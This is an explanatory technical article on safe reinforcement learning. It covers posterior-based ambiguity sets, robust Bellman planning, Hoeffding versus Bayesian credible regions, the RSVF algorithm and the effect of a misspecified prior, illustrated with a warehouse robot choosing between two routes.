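# Safe reinforcement learning with posterior-based ambiguity sets under model misspecification

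## Safe learning agents, posteriors and ambiguity sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, observes the results and adjusts its behavior according to the numerical rewards it receives. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where a wrong action can wreck a robot or harm a patient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field broadly, including methods that seek a high expected reward while maintaining reasonable performance or respecting constraints, whether the agent is still learning or already in use.

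An agent rarely knows exactly how its environment will respond, because many models fit its finite record of past events about equally well. One cautious way to plan is to gather the plausible models into an ambiguity set and choose the behaviour with the best worst-case performance across the set. Bayesian methods build this set by starting with a probability distribution over models, updating it on the data, and keeping a region that holds most of the updated probability. The resulting plan comes with a guarantee, for instance that the agent will earn at least a certain amount with probability 95%. That guarantee normally assumes that the true environment is among the models considered (realizability) and that the starting distribution was sensible. Misspecification is a mismatch between such assumptions and the process that produces the data, and it can make the 95% figure meaningless.

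### A robot with two routes

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, which give the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

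A warehouse robot has three states: Base, Delivered and Jammed. From Delivered it collects a reward of 1 and returns to Base, and from Jammed it returns to Base with no reward. At Base it chooses between two routes. The robot knows the long route's probabilities: it reaches Delivered with probability 0.3 and otherwise turns back to Base, so it never jams. The short route leads to Delivered with probability 0.5, to Jammed with probability 0.2 and back to Base with probability 0.3, but the robot does not know these probabilities. The layout adapts an example from Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and the short route's probabilities come from an example that Petrik and Russell (2019) use for a different purpose in *Beyond Confidence Regions*.

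A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may depend on the whole history; a stationary policy looks only at the current state. The return of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Let it be 0.9. The value function $v(s)$ is the return from starting in state $s$. For the policy "always take the short route" it satisfies three equations:

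$$v(\text{Delivered})=1+0.9\,v(\text{Base}),\qquad v(\text{Jammed})=0.9\,v(\text{Base}),$$
$$v(\text{Base})=0.9\,\big(0.3\,v(\text{Base})+0.2\,v(\text{Jammed})+0.5\,v(\text{Delivered})\big).$$

Solving them gives $v(\text{Base})\approx 2.76$, and the same calculation for the long route gives 2.13. A robot that knows the true probabilities should therefore take the short route.

Larger problems need a more systematic method. The best value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted expected next value:

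$$v(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big).$$

One can compute $v$ by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to $v$. The actions that attain the maximum at $v$ form an optimal stationary policy. Both the iteration and the choice of maximizing actions require knowing $P$.

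### Two meanings of safety

"Safe" can mean either of two things when applied to a learning agent, and a method that achieves one does not necessarily achieve the other.

Safety can mean having a reliable forecast of a policy's return before deployment. Petrik and Russell study the batch setting, in which someone must compute a policy from a fixed log of past transitions without further experiments, as in medicine or farming. They define a safe return estimate as a number $\tilde\rho(\pi)$ that lies below the policy's true return with probability at least $1-\delta$. A low estimate is still useful, because the people in charge can then decide to collect more data or keep their current policy. The definition only guards against overestimating the return, so a policy under which the robot jams can still have a safe estimate.

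The other is keeping to constraints, possibly from the first action. The usual formalism is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function and a cost limit to the ordinary model. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) define the task as maximising the return subject to an expected total cost of at most $d$. If each jam gives the robot a cost of 1, discounted like the reward, the expected total cost is about 1.10 for the short route and 0 for the long route. A limit of $d=1$ therefore rules out always taking the short route, even though its return is higher.

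Many algorithms for constrained MDPs satisfy the cost limit only once they have finished learning, and may exceed it before then. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires safe exploration, which means that the policy $\pi_n$ the agent runs in each episode $n$ must have an expected cost of at most $d$ in the real environment. This is difficult for the robot, which can learn the short route's jam rate only by risking jams. Vignola and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge, no policy could be certified as safe. They therefore assume that at least one policy, here the long route, is safe under every model the agent admits at the outset.

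Even this requirement is weaker than it may sound, because it limits only an expectation. A torque limit on a robot arm has to hold at every instant, and Kushwaha and colleagues treat such instantaneous constraints separately. The earlier *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) treats exploration as safe only if the agent can still return with at least a preset probability. In its grid-world experiments, an agent with that probability set to 1 would not risk moving east, despite much higher exploration bonuses there, but it did move east when the probability was set lower.

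The lowest return under any model in an ambiguity set is a lower bound on the agent's return, which serves as a forecast. The highest cost under any model in the set is an upper bound on its cost, which the agent uses to decide what it may try.

### From counts to a posterior

To build such a set from data, a Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models that describes how plausible each one seems before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each model. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to sum to one, which gives the posterior.

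For the short route a model is just a triple of probabilities $p=(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ for ending up at Base, Jammed or Delivered. The convenient prior for such triples is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\,p_3^{\alpha_3-1}.$$

With $\alpha=(1,1,1)$ the density is flat and every triple is equally plausible. Suppose, again using Petrik and Russell's numbers, that the log contains ten trips on the short route, of which three ended back at Base, two in a jam and five in a delivery. The likelihood is proportional to $p_1^3p_2^2p_3^5$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $(4,3,6)$. Updating adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters, which can themselves be read as counts of imaginary trips.

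The posterior mean is $(4/13,\,3/13,\,6/13)$, or roughly $(0.31,\,0.23,\,0.46)$. Planning with this average model gives the short route a return of 2.56, which is still higher than the long route's.

The outcome of each trip is random even to someone who knows the true triple. The robot faces a second uncertainty because it does not know the triple. This uncertainty about which model is true is called epistemic uncertainty, and data reduce it. Because the triple is the same on every trip, the outcome of each trip helps predict the next. The posterior probability of a delivery is now 6/13, and one more delivery would raise it to 7/14.

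### Ambiguity sets and the robust Bellman operator

The mean throws away everything the posterior says about how wrong the mean might be. A robust MDP keeps that information in the form of an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ and solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P).$$

Why not simply put every model with positive posterior density into the set? Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat the transition probabilities as random variables and recover the robust MDP as the case where the agent looks only at the worst value those variables can take. A Dirichlet posterior, however, gives positive density to triples arbitrarily close to a certain jam. The guaranteed return of the short route would be zero after ten trips or ten million. The set has to be smaller than that, and a common choice is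 a ball around a central estimate $\bar p_{s,a}$:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\{\,p:\ \lVert p-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1\le\psi_{s,a}\,\}.$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and $\psi_{s,a}$ is the radius. Planning then goes much as before, with the robust Bellman operator in place of the ordinary one:

$$(\hat T v)(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^{\top}v\big).$$

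This operator evaluates each action under the worst transition vector in that action's set, then selects the action with the best worst-case value. It also shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$, so applying it repeatedly converges to a robust value function.

The short route has a radius of 0.4 around the posterior mean, and the long route has a radius of zero because its probabilities are familiar. Of the three possible next states, Delivered has the highest value and Jammed the lowest. The worst probability vector within the radius therefore moves 0.2 of probability from Delivered to Jammed, which is half the radius because the distance counts both the loss and the gain. The probabilities become roughly $(0.31,\,0.43,\,0.26)$, and the short route's return falls from 2.56 to 1.45. The long route still earns 2.13, so the robust policy takes it. The policy switches routes at a radius of about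 0.16. Under the true probabilities, which the robot cannot see, the short route would have earned 2.76, so caution lowers the robot's return by about 0.6.

In exchange, the robot gets a lower bound on its return. If the true model lies in the set, every policy's true return is at least its minimum return over the set. Grand-Clément gives the probabilistic version as an exercise: the probability that the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return is no smaller than the probability that the set contains the true model. This holds even though the planner chose the policy after seeing the data, because a set that contains the true model gives a valid bound for all policies at once. The bound can also hold when the true model lies outside the set, since that model may still give the policy a higher return than the worst model inside.

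The formula for $\hat T$ takes a separate minimum for each state-action pair. This is valid when the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that it is a product of one set per state-action pair, so any allowed vector for one pair can occur with any allowed vector for another. Grand-Clément calls this sa-rectangularity. A weaker form, s-rectangularity, requires independence between states but lets the actions within a state share an unknown.

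The difference can be large. In Grand-Clément's original version of the robot's problem, a single unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 governs both routes. The short route delivers with probability $p$ and the long route with probability $1-p$, and each jams otherwise. A robot that flips a fair coin at Base delivers half the time whatever $p$ is, which guarantees a return of 2.37. If the ambiguity set is forced into a product over actions, the worst case becomes a certain jam on both routes, which no value of $p$ produces, and the guarantee drops to zero.

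The shape of the set also determines whether memory helps. If $p$ must be exactly 0 or 1, a single trip reveals which route works, and a policy that remembers the result guarantees 4.29. If every value in between is also allowed, the worst case is $p=1/2$, where there is nothing to learn and the guarantee falls back to 2.37.

Rectangularity is pessimistic, but dropping it can make computation harder. Grand-Clément shows that, for general convex sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is at least s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Posteriors often lead to rectangular sets. Benyamine and colleagues note that when the unknown transitions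 out of different states are independent, the set of possible models is s-rectangular, and a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action makes it a product over actions as well.

### What the stated probability refers to

A set that contains the truth "with probability 95%" can mean two quite different things.

In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed and the true model is random. A 95% credible region is a set that contains 95% of the posterior probability, given this log of ten trips and this prior. There are infinitely many such sets, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) treats the choice among them as a decision problem, based on the loss from including or leaving out particular values.

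In the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the data are random. A 95% confidence region comes from a procedure whose regions would contain the true model in at least 95% of repeated logs, whatever the true model is. This success rate is the procedure's coverage, and it is not the probability that one particular region contains the true model. Good coverage alone does not make an interval useful. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) mentions frequentist constructions that sometimes return an empty interval or one that fills the whole physically possible range.

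Credible regions do have a coverage property, but only an average one. Write $C(D)$ for the region computed from data $D$. For every $D$ the posterior probability that the true model $\theta$ lies in $C(D)$ is 0.95. Average over all the datasets that the prior and the likelihood together would generate, and the joint probability that $\theta$ lies in $C(D)$ is still 0.95. The same joint probability can also be added up in the other order, by fixing $\theta$ first, asking how often $C(D)$ captures it, and then weighting by the prior $\pi(\theta)$:

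$$\int \text{coverage}(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta=0.95.$$

Heinrich and colleagues prove this as the average coverage theorem. If a firm has thousands of warehouses whose short-route probabilities follow the flat Dirichlet prior, about 95% of the credible regions will contain the true probabilities for their warehouses. Coverage at a particular warehouse may be well under 95% if its short route is unusual, with higher coverage elsewhere making up the average. Heinrich and colleagues point out that a 95% credible interval can have zero coverage for some true values.

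Coverage need not be poor. In their simplest example, a counter records random events at an unknown rate, with a flat prior and a 90% upper limit on the rate. Coverage starts at 100% for tiny rates and moves in jumps, falling from about 98% to 90% as the true rate passes 3.89, but never goes below 90%. They also play down their theorem, calling average coverage "of academic rather than practical interest", because under a flat prior the average mostly reflects large rates that nobody is looking for.

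Much of the poor coverage in the bad cases comes from the prior. *On frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible sets for estimation of the mean* (2020) analyses a prior that puts positive probability on exactly zero and none in a band on either side of it. Coverage is 100% at zero and 0% in the rest of the band. In *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018), the unknown is an entire function. A prior concentrated on functions smoother than the true one leads to "disastrous" coverage, while one concentrated on rougher functions gives regions so wide that they nearly always contain the true function.

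When the number of unknowns is fixed and small, as with the robot's triple, credible sets turn into confidence sets as data accumulate, under mild conditions, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) warns that this guarantee does not carry over to models with very many or infinitely many unknowns, where even textbook Gaussian priors can produce credible sets whose coverage tends to zero. The gap between the two readings therefore matters more for an agent that learns a whole function describing how its body moves than for one that learns a small table of transition probabilities.

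### How a model can be misspecified

The average coverage theorem takes for granted that the likelihood is right and that the posterior is computed exactly. "Misspecification" in the literature can refer to a failure at any of several points:

- The prior can be bad, giving little weight to models near the truth. An engineer who is sure of the short route might start the robot with a Dirichlet prior of $(1,1,98)$; after the same ten trips the posterior mean for a delivery is still 0.94, against a true 0.5.
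- The model class can omit the truth, which is a failure of realizability. If the robot jams more often when its battery is low, and battery level is not part of the state, then no fixed triple of probabilities is correct.
- The noise model can be wrong. Vignola and colleagues assume that random disturbances to the motion are independent and Gaussian, whereas a wheel that occasionally slips on oil produces rare, very large errors.
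- The data can be contaminated. Petrik and Russell's one assumption about their log is that each recorded next state really came from the true transition probabilities, and a faulty sensor that files some jams as deliveries violates it.
- The posterior can be approximate, so that the computer works with a different distribution from the one Bayes' rule prescribes. Petrik and Russell assume enough posterior samples to make sampling error negligible, while the large-scale version of Vignola and colleagues' method stands in for the posterior with a finite ensemble of neural networks.

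## Robust planning with credible regions from a posterior

The radius of 0.4 that sent the warehouse robot down the long route was arbitrary. A planner who wants to guarantee a return with 95% probability has to derive the radius from data, and Petrik and Russell compare several ways to do it. The usual method uses no prior and produces very large sets. Computing the radius from the posterior produces smaller ones. Their own algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), does not require the set to contain the true model with high probability, but still gives a safe return estimate.

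### When a robust value is safe

Write $P^\star$ for the true transition probabilities and $D$ for the log of past transitions. In symbols, a safe return estimate $\tilde\rho(\pi)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\tilde\rho(\pi)\le R(\pi,P^\star)\ \big|\ D\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The probability here is posterior probability, and the robust planner's estimate is the policy's worst-case return over the ambiguity set.

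Comparing whole returns is awkward, because a return depends on every transition the agent will ever make. Petrik and Russell reduce the problem to single steps. Let $T^\pi$ be the ordinary Bellman update for a fixed policy under the true probabilities, and $\hat T^\pi$ its robust counterpart. The true value function satisfies $v=T^\pi v$ and the robust one satisfies $\hat v=\hat T^\pi\hat v$. Their lemma states that

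$$\hat T^\pi\hat v\le T^\pi\hat v\ \text{ in every state}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat v\le v\ \text{ in every state.}$$

Petrik and Russell prove it by inverting a matrix, but there is a shorter proof. Let $M$ be the largest amount by which $\hat v$ exceeds $v$ in any state. In that state $\hat v$ is at most $T^\pi\hat v$, and $T^\pi\hat v$ exceeds $T^\pi v=v$ by $\gamma$ times an average of the excesses at the next states. That average is at most $M$, so $M\le\gamma M$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $M$ cannot be positive.

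The rewards are the same on both sides of the condition and cancel. What remains, for each state $s$ and the action $a$ that the policy takes there, is

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}p^{\top}\hat v\ \le\ (p^\star_{s,a})^{\top}\hat v. \qquad (1)$$

The average next value under the worst model in the set must be no higher than under the true model, $p^\star_{s,a}$. Any set that contains $p^\star_{s,a}$ meets this condition, and guarantees are usually proved by showing that the set contains it. But the condition only has to hold for one value function, $\hat v$.

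### The Hoeffding set

The usual construction puts a ball around the observed frequencies $\bar p_{s,a}$ and makes it large enough to catch the truth whatever the truth is. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n_{s,a}$ logged transitions from the pair $(s,a)$, its radius is

$$\psi^H_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}\,.$$

The formula for the radius follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The $L_1$ distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its mean. For one group, it implies that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by more than $\psi/2$ with probability at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. There are at most $2^S$ groups and $SA$ state-action pairs, and by the union bound,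 the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. Setting that sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\psi$ gives the radius.

Suppose the robot has logged ten trips on the short route, and $\delta=0.05$. For simplicity, we give the next states values $v=(0,0,1)$, so that $p^\top v$ is the probability of a delivery. Only one pair is uncertain, so $SA$ becomes 1 and the radius is $\sqrt{0.2\log 160}\approx1.01$. The worst model can shift a probability of about 0.504, half the radius, away from Delivered. Five of the ten trips ended in a delivery, so the observed frequency is only 0.5 and the guaranteed probability of a delivery is zero.

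The $2^S$ inside the logarithm makes the radius grow roughly with the square root of the number of states, so each state-action pair needs a number of samples proportional to $S$ to keep the radius fixed. The number of pairs also grows with $S$, so the total number of logged samples must grow about quadratically. Petrik and Russell call the resulting policies "hopelessly conservative" in the conference version of their paper.

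To find out how much of this comes from the crude counting of groups, Petrik and Russell derive a tighter version for value functions whose ranking of the states is known in advance. The ranking leaves only about $S$ groups that matter, instead of $2^S$. For the robot, the radius falls only to 0.90, which raises the guaranteed probability of a delivery to about 0.05.

A great advantage of the Hoeffding set is that its 95% coverage guarantee holds over repeated logs for every possible $P^\star$, with no prior. Researchers still build guarantees on sets that contain the true model. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) divides the permitted error probability among the learned distributions so that the set contains the unknown model with the chosen confidence. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) extends the idea to continuous states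 by tuning the radii until the sets contain the true distribution. When the radius shrinks like $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$ with the number of observations $N$, the guarantee also requires the deployment environment to match the one that produced the log, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) points out.

### A credible region from sorted samples

Petrik and Russell's Bayesian set, which they abbreviate as BCI, is also a ball, but its centre is the posterior mean and its radius is the smallest one that leaves out little enough posterior probability:

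$$\psi^B_{s,a}=\min\Big\{\psi\ge0:\ \mathbb{P}\big[\lVert p^\star_{s,a}-\bar p_{s,a}\rVert_1>\psi\ \big|\ D\big]<\tfrac{\delta}{SA}\Big\}.$$

No formula gives this number, but a computer can approximate it by sorting:

1. Draw many transition vectors from the posterior for the pair $(s,a)$.
2. Average them to get the centre $\bar p_{s,a}$.
3. Compute each sample's distance from the centre and sort the distances.
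4. Take as the radius the distance that only a share $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples exceeds.

The procedure works for any posterior you can sample from, even if the model is complex and the posterior has no closed form. It also works with other distances. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) uses it with weighted norms, which weight errors in the probabilities of some next states more heavily than others.

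About 95% of the robot's Dirichlet $(4,3,6)$ posterior lies within 0.58 of its mean. In the worst model in this ball, the probability of Delivered is 0.29 below its mean, which leaves a guaranteed delivery probability of 0.17. This improvement on zero comes from the flat prior and from using a radius computed for this posterior instead of a bound that has to hold for every distribution.

The sorting step needs many samples to estimate the radius reliably. Petrik and Russell draw 1,000 per state-action pair. One of their test problems has 20 states, two actions and $\delta=0.1$, so $\delta/(SA)$ is 0.0025. The radius then depends on the two or three most extreme samples out of 1,000, so the estimate behind the guarantee is noisy.

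### Why the set need not contain the truth

A credible region is larger than condition (1) requires. If it contains the truth with probability $1-\delta$, then

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}p^\top v\le(p^\star_{s,a})^\top v\ \text{ for every } v\ \Big|\ D\Big]\ge1-\delta ,$$

which protects every conceivable value function at once. The lemma needs the inequality only for $\hat v$:

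$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}p^\top\hat v\le(p^\star_{s,a})^\top\hat v\ \Big|\ D\Big]\ge1-\delta .$$

In the robot example, the first version is more conservative than necessary. A model in which 90% of trips end in a delivery lies well outside the credible ball, but if that model is correct, leaving it out only makes the forecast too low. Because $v=(0,0,1)$, a wrong split between Base and Jammed doesn't affect the forecast. The ball excludes 5% of the posterior, and models with a delivery probability below the guaranteed 0.17 account for less than one percentage point of that. The guarantee therefore holds with more than 99% posterior probability, although only 95% was required, and the forecast is lower than it needed to be.

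Using the full 5% is easy when the value function is known. The delivery probability has a Beta(6, 7) posterior, whose 5% quantile is about 0.245. This is a safe estimate because the true delivery probability exceeds it with posterior probability 95%. An ambiguity set containing a single model, such as $(0.431,\,0.324,\,0.245)$, can produce this estimate. The posterior probability that this model is exactly the true one is zero, but the set doesn't need to contain the true model for the estimate to be safe, because the true delivery probability is probably higher than the model's.

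This reasoning depends on $\hat v$ being a fixed vector. It is fixed in the Bayesian setting, where the planner computes it from a given log. In the frequentist setting, the log is random, so $\hat v$ is too. A log that happens to overstate the frequency of deliveries also changes the value function and the policy, so the errors and the direction in which they matter depend on each other. Covering all value functions is one way to handle that dependence. The Petrik and Russell conference version accordingly states that RSVF does not work for frequentist guarantees.

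The idea comes from work on one-off decisions under uncertainty. Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied constraints such as a limit on the probability that a shop runs out of stock. Gupta required that every decision the robust planner accepts satisfy the true constraint with posterior probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a condition called posterior feasibility, and identified the smallest convex ambiguity set that meets this requirement when data are plentiful. Sets with the corresponding frequentist guarantee are larger, in at least some directions, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of unknown parameters.

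For a Gaussian posterior, a 95% lower bound on one average lies 1.64 standard deviations below its mean, however many unknowns there are. An ellipsoid containing 95% of the whole distribution must extend 2.4 standard deviations with two unknowns and 11.2 with a hundred, which is where the $\sqrt d$ comes from. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reached the same conclusion for Markov decision processes, finding credible regions unnecessarily large for optimising a percentile of the return.

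Gupta's reduction in set size requires the constraint to be concave in the unknown parameters. A set that protects even one particular convex quadratic function has to be about as large as the frequentist ones. A return over many steps multiplies transition probabilities together, and Grand-Clément shows that it need not be a well-behaved function of them. But the one-step average $p^\top\hat v$ is linear in $p$, and so concave. The safe-update lemma therefore lets Petrik and Russell extend the idea to sequential problems.

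### How RSVF works

In a real planning problem, nobody knows $\hat v$ in advance, because the robust value function depends on the ambiguity set, and the best ambiguity set depends in turn on that function.

Intersecting the ideal sets for all possible value functions can make some forecasts too optimistic. For a single $v$, the ideal set is the half-space of models whose average next value is at least the chosen posterior quantile, so the minimum over it is exactly the quantile. The intersection is smaller than each half-space, so its minimum, which serves as the forecast, can lie above the quantile for some $v$. According to the Petrik and Russell conference poster, the intersection works only if the posterior quantile of $p^\top v$ is a convex function of $v$. Some distributions have this property, but it does not hold in general.

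RSVF protects a short list of value functions and extends the list when necessary. For a pair $(s,a)$ and a value function $v$, let $g_{s,a}(v)$ be the number that $(p^\star_{s,a})^\top v$ exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The computer finds it by drawing samples from the posterior, computing $p^\top v$ for each and sorting the results. Now define

$$\mathcal{K}_{s,a}(v)=\{\,p:\ p^\top v\le g_{s,a}(v)\,\}.$$

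These models give forecasts low enough to be safe. An ambiguity set satisfies the one-step condition for $v$ with the required probability exactly when it contains at least one of them, because its lowest forecast is then at most $g_{s,a}(v)$. Otherwise, every forecast in the set exceeds $g_{s,a}(v)$, and even the lowest is too high more often than the condition allows.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

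1. Choose an initial value function. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, a short early version of the work, use the one that is optimal for the posterior mean.
2. Add the current value function to the list $\mathcal{V}$.
3. For every pair $(s,a)$, find the smallest $L_1$ ball that touches $\mathcal{K}_{s,a}(v)$ for every $v$ on the list. Both its centre and its radius are free, and a linear program computes them.
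4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which gives a new value function $\hat v$ and a new policy.
5. Check whether every ball touches $\mathcal{K}_{s,a}(\hat v)$ for the new $\hat v$. If so, return the policy and its robust return. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The balls stay small as long as the list is short. Suppose the list for the robot's short route contains $(0,0,1)$ and $(2,1,0)$, two value functions that rank the next states in opposite orders. The smallest ball that touches both sets of pessimistic models has a radius of about 0.28, half that of the credible region.

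Petrik and Russell's safety theorem guarantees that if the loop stops, the return estimate is safe with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. This is because, when the loop stops, each state-action pair's one-step condition fails with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$. By the union bound, all the conditions hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, and by the lemma they imply $\hat v\le v$.

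The loop may never stop, because each new ball can produce a new value function for which that ball gives no safety guarantee. Russel and Petrik observe that the value functions never increase from one round to the next, and suggest stopping once they drop below the value BCI gives. In the conference version, the program switches to BCI after 100 rounds. The output is safe either way, but if the loop does not stop on its own, the user ends up with BCI's credible region.

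The theorem also doesn't establish how high the estimate will be. Petrik and Russell point out that a planner could also get a safe estimate by assuming the lowest possible reward at every step. They prove no bound on RSVF's advantage over BCI, and they remark that a suitable prior can make this advantage arbitrarily large or small.

The advantage is considerable for the robot. The table also lists the guaranteed return of always taking the short route, computed with the robot's full value function from the original problem, and the number of trips after which the robust policy would switch from the long route to the short one. The last column assumes that the log keeps its 3:2:5 proportions as it grows.

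| Construction | Guaranteed delivery probability after 10 trips | Guaranteed return after 10 trips | Trips needed before the short route wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set | 0 | 0 | about 190 |
| Credible region (BCI) | 0.17 | 0.96 | about 90 |
| Posterior quantile, the target of RSVF | 0.245 | 1.45 | about 45 |

After ten trips, all three guarantees are still below the long route's 2.13. The smaller sets help by shortening the time the robot spends on the inferior route.

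RSVF's guarantee, however, covers only the policy it outputs, whereas the Hoeffding set and the credible region bound the return of every policy simultaneously. If the operator overrides one of that policy's actions or changes the rewards, the value function changes and RSVF has to recompute its sets.

### The experiments

Petrik and Russell begin with a test of a single step. An action taken in one state leads to one of five next states, with known values 1 to 5. The prior over the transition probabilities is a flat Dirichlet distribution. For each dataset size, up to 100 samples, they simulated 200 datasets and computed a lower bound at 95% confidence from each. They scored every method on the gap between its bound and the true optimal value, and on how often the bound was too high.

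BCI's bounds were closer to the true value than both Hoeffding bounds, and RSVF's were closer still. RSVF's bounds were too high in about 5% of the datasets, the rate that 95% confidence permits, compared with 0% for BCI and the Hoeffding sets. Planning with the posterior mean came closest to the true value but gave no meaningful protection against overestimates.

The experiment's design nearly guaranteed the 5% result. Since the values of the next states were given, RSVF needed only one round and reduced to taking the posterior's 5% quantile. Petrik and Russell also drew the true transition probabilities from the same prior that the method assumed. By the average coverage theorem, a correctly computed 5% quantile must then be too high 5% of the time on average. The test shows that the software computes the quantile properly and that BCI is more conservative than necessary, but it doesn't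 show how RSVF behaves when the prior is misspecified.

A variant of the test used an informative prior. The states were stock levels, and demand was normally distributed with a known spread and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean was centred on 3 units. BCI was now much tighter than the Hoeffding bounds, because they don't use prior knowledge about demand. RSVF was again the tightest, and the violation rates hardly changed. The true mean demand was again drawn from the assumed prior.

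The remaining tests involved complete planning problems. In RiverSwim, a standard benchmark, an agent has to swim upstream to reach the large reward. With a flat Dirichlet prior over all states and 100 repetitions, BCI improved only slightly on the Hoeffding sets, while RSVF improved significantly on BCI. In the second problem, a manager decides in each period whether to treat an invasive species whose population grows exponentially up to a ceiling. The manager sees only a noisy count, sorted into 20 levels. BCI benefited from the informative prior that the growth model supplied, but RSVF again did better. In the 2018 version, Russel and Petrik reported that RSVF's bounds were almost twice as tight as BCI's.

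In both problems every robust method, including RSVF, had a violation rate of 0%. RiverSwim is a fixed benchmark and not a draw from the prior, so its result is at least mild evidence that the guarantee can hold even with a poor prior. But data soon outweigh a flat prior, and the 0% rate mostly reflects how conservative the methods still are. Russel and Petrik attribute this conservatism to the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity. The union bound is conservative because it requires the one-step condition to hold for all state-action pairs at once. The total return is overestimated only if the overestimates in some states outweigh the safety margins in all the others, which is much rarer than the condition failing for some pair. The follow-up *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) also builds its credible regions separately for each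 state and action, and lists this as a notable limitation.

### What the prior contributes

In the published peer reviews of Petrik and Russell, one reviewer raised the most direct challenge to the method, objecting that any Bayesian approach to safety is only as good as its prior, whereas people want safety guarantees precisely for situations they do not understand well. The reviewer asked for an experiment with a bad prior and recommended acceptance after reading the reply, but the conference version has no such experiment.

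The robot example shows that the objection is serious. With the overconfident engineer's prior of $(1,1,98)$, the same ten trips give a 5% quantile of about 0.89 for the probability of a delivery. RSVF would certify that value with 95% confidence, although the true probability is 0.5. The Hoeffding set does not depend on the prior, so it still gives a lower bound of zero, which is correct but useless. In the ordinary case, the prior is roughly right and the Bayesian sets save the robot a hundred trips or more.

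The same reviewer asked why anyone with an accurate prior would need robustness, since they could compute the policy with the best average return over the posterior. The answer depends on whether the decision maker cares more about the average return or about how low the return could plausibly be. Planning with the posterior mean gives the short route a return of 2.56, but its 5% lower bound is only 1.45. A firm that can absorb the loss from one bad warehouse may reasonably go by the average. A hospital choosing a treatment policy from a fixed set of records has more reason to look at the lower figure, since it may have no chance to average its losses over many deployments. In the Petrik and Russell conference version, the ideal objective is therefore to find the policy whose return has the highest lower percentile under the posterior. Finding that policy exactly is NP-hard, and the robust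 MDP provides a tractable lower bound on that percentile.

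## Optimising a percentile of the posterior directly

An ambiguity set is only a means of finding a policy whose return will probably be high enough. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, made that goal the objective itself. Their percentile criterion looks for a policy $\pi$ and the highest number $y$ that the policy's return reaches with posterior probability $1-\delta$:

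$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}\big[R(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\ \big|\ D\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $\tilde P$ is a transition model drawn at random from the posterior. For a fixed policy, the best $y$ is the $\delta$-quantile of its return, known in finance as the value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta$. It is the highest safe estimate of that policy's return under the posterior.

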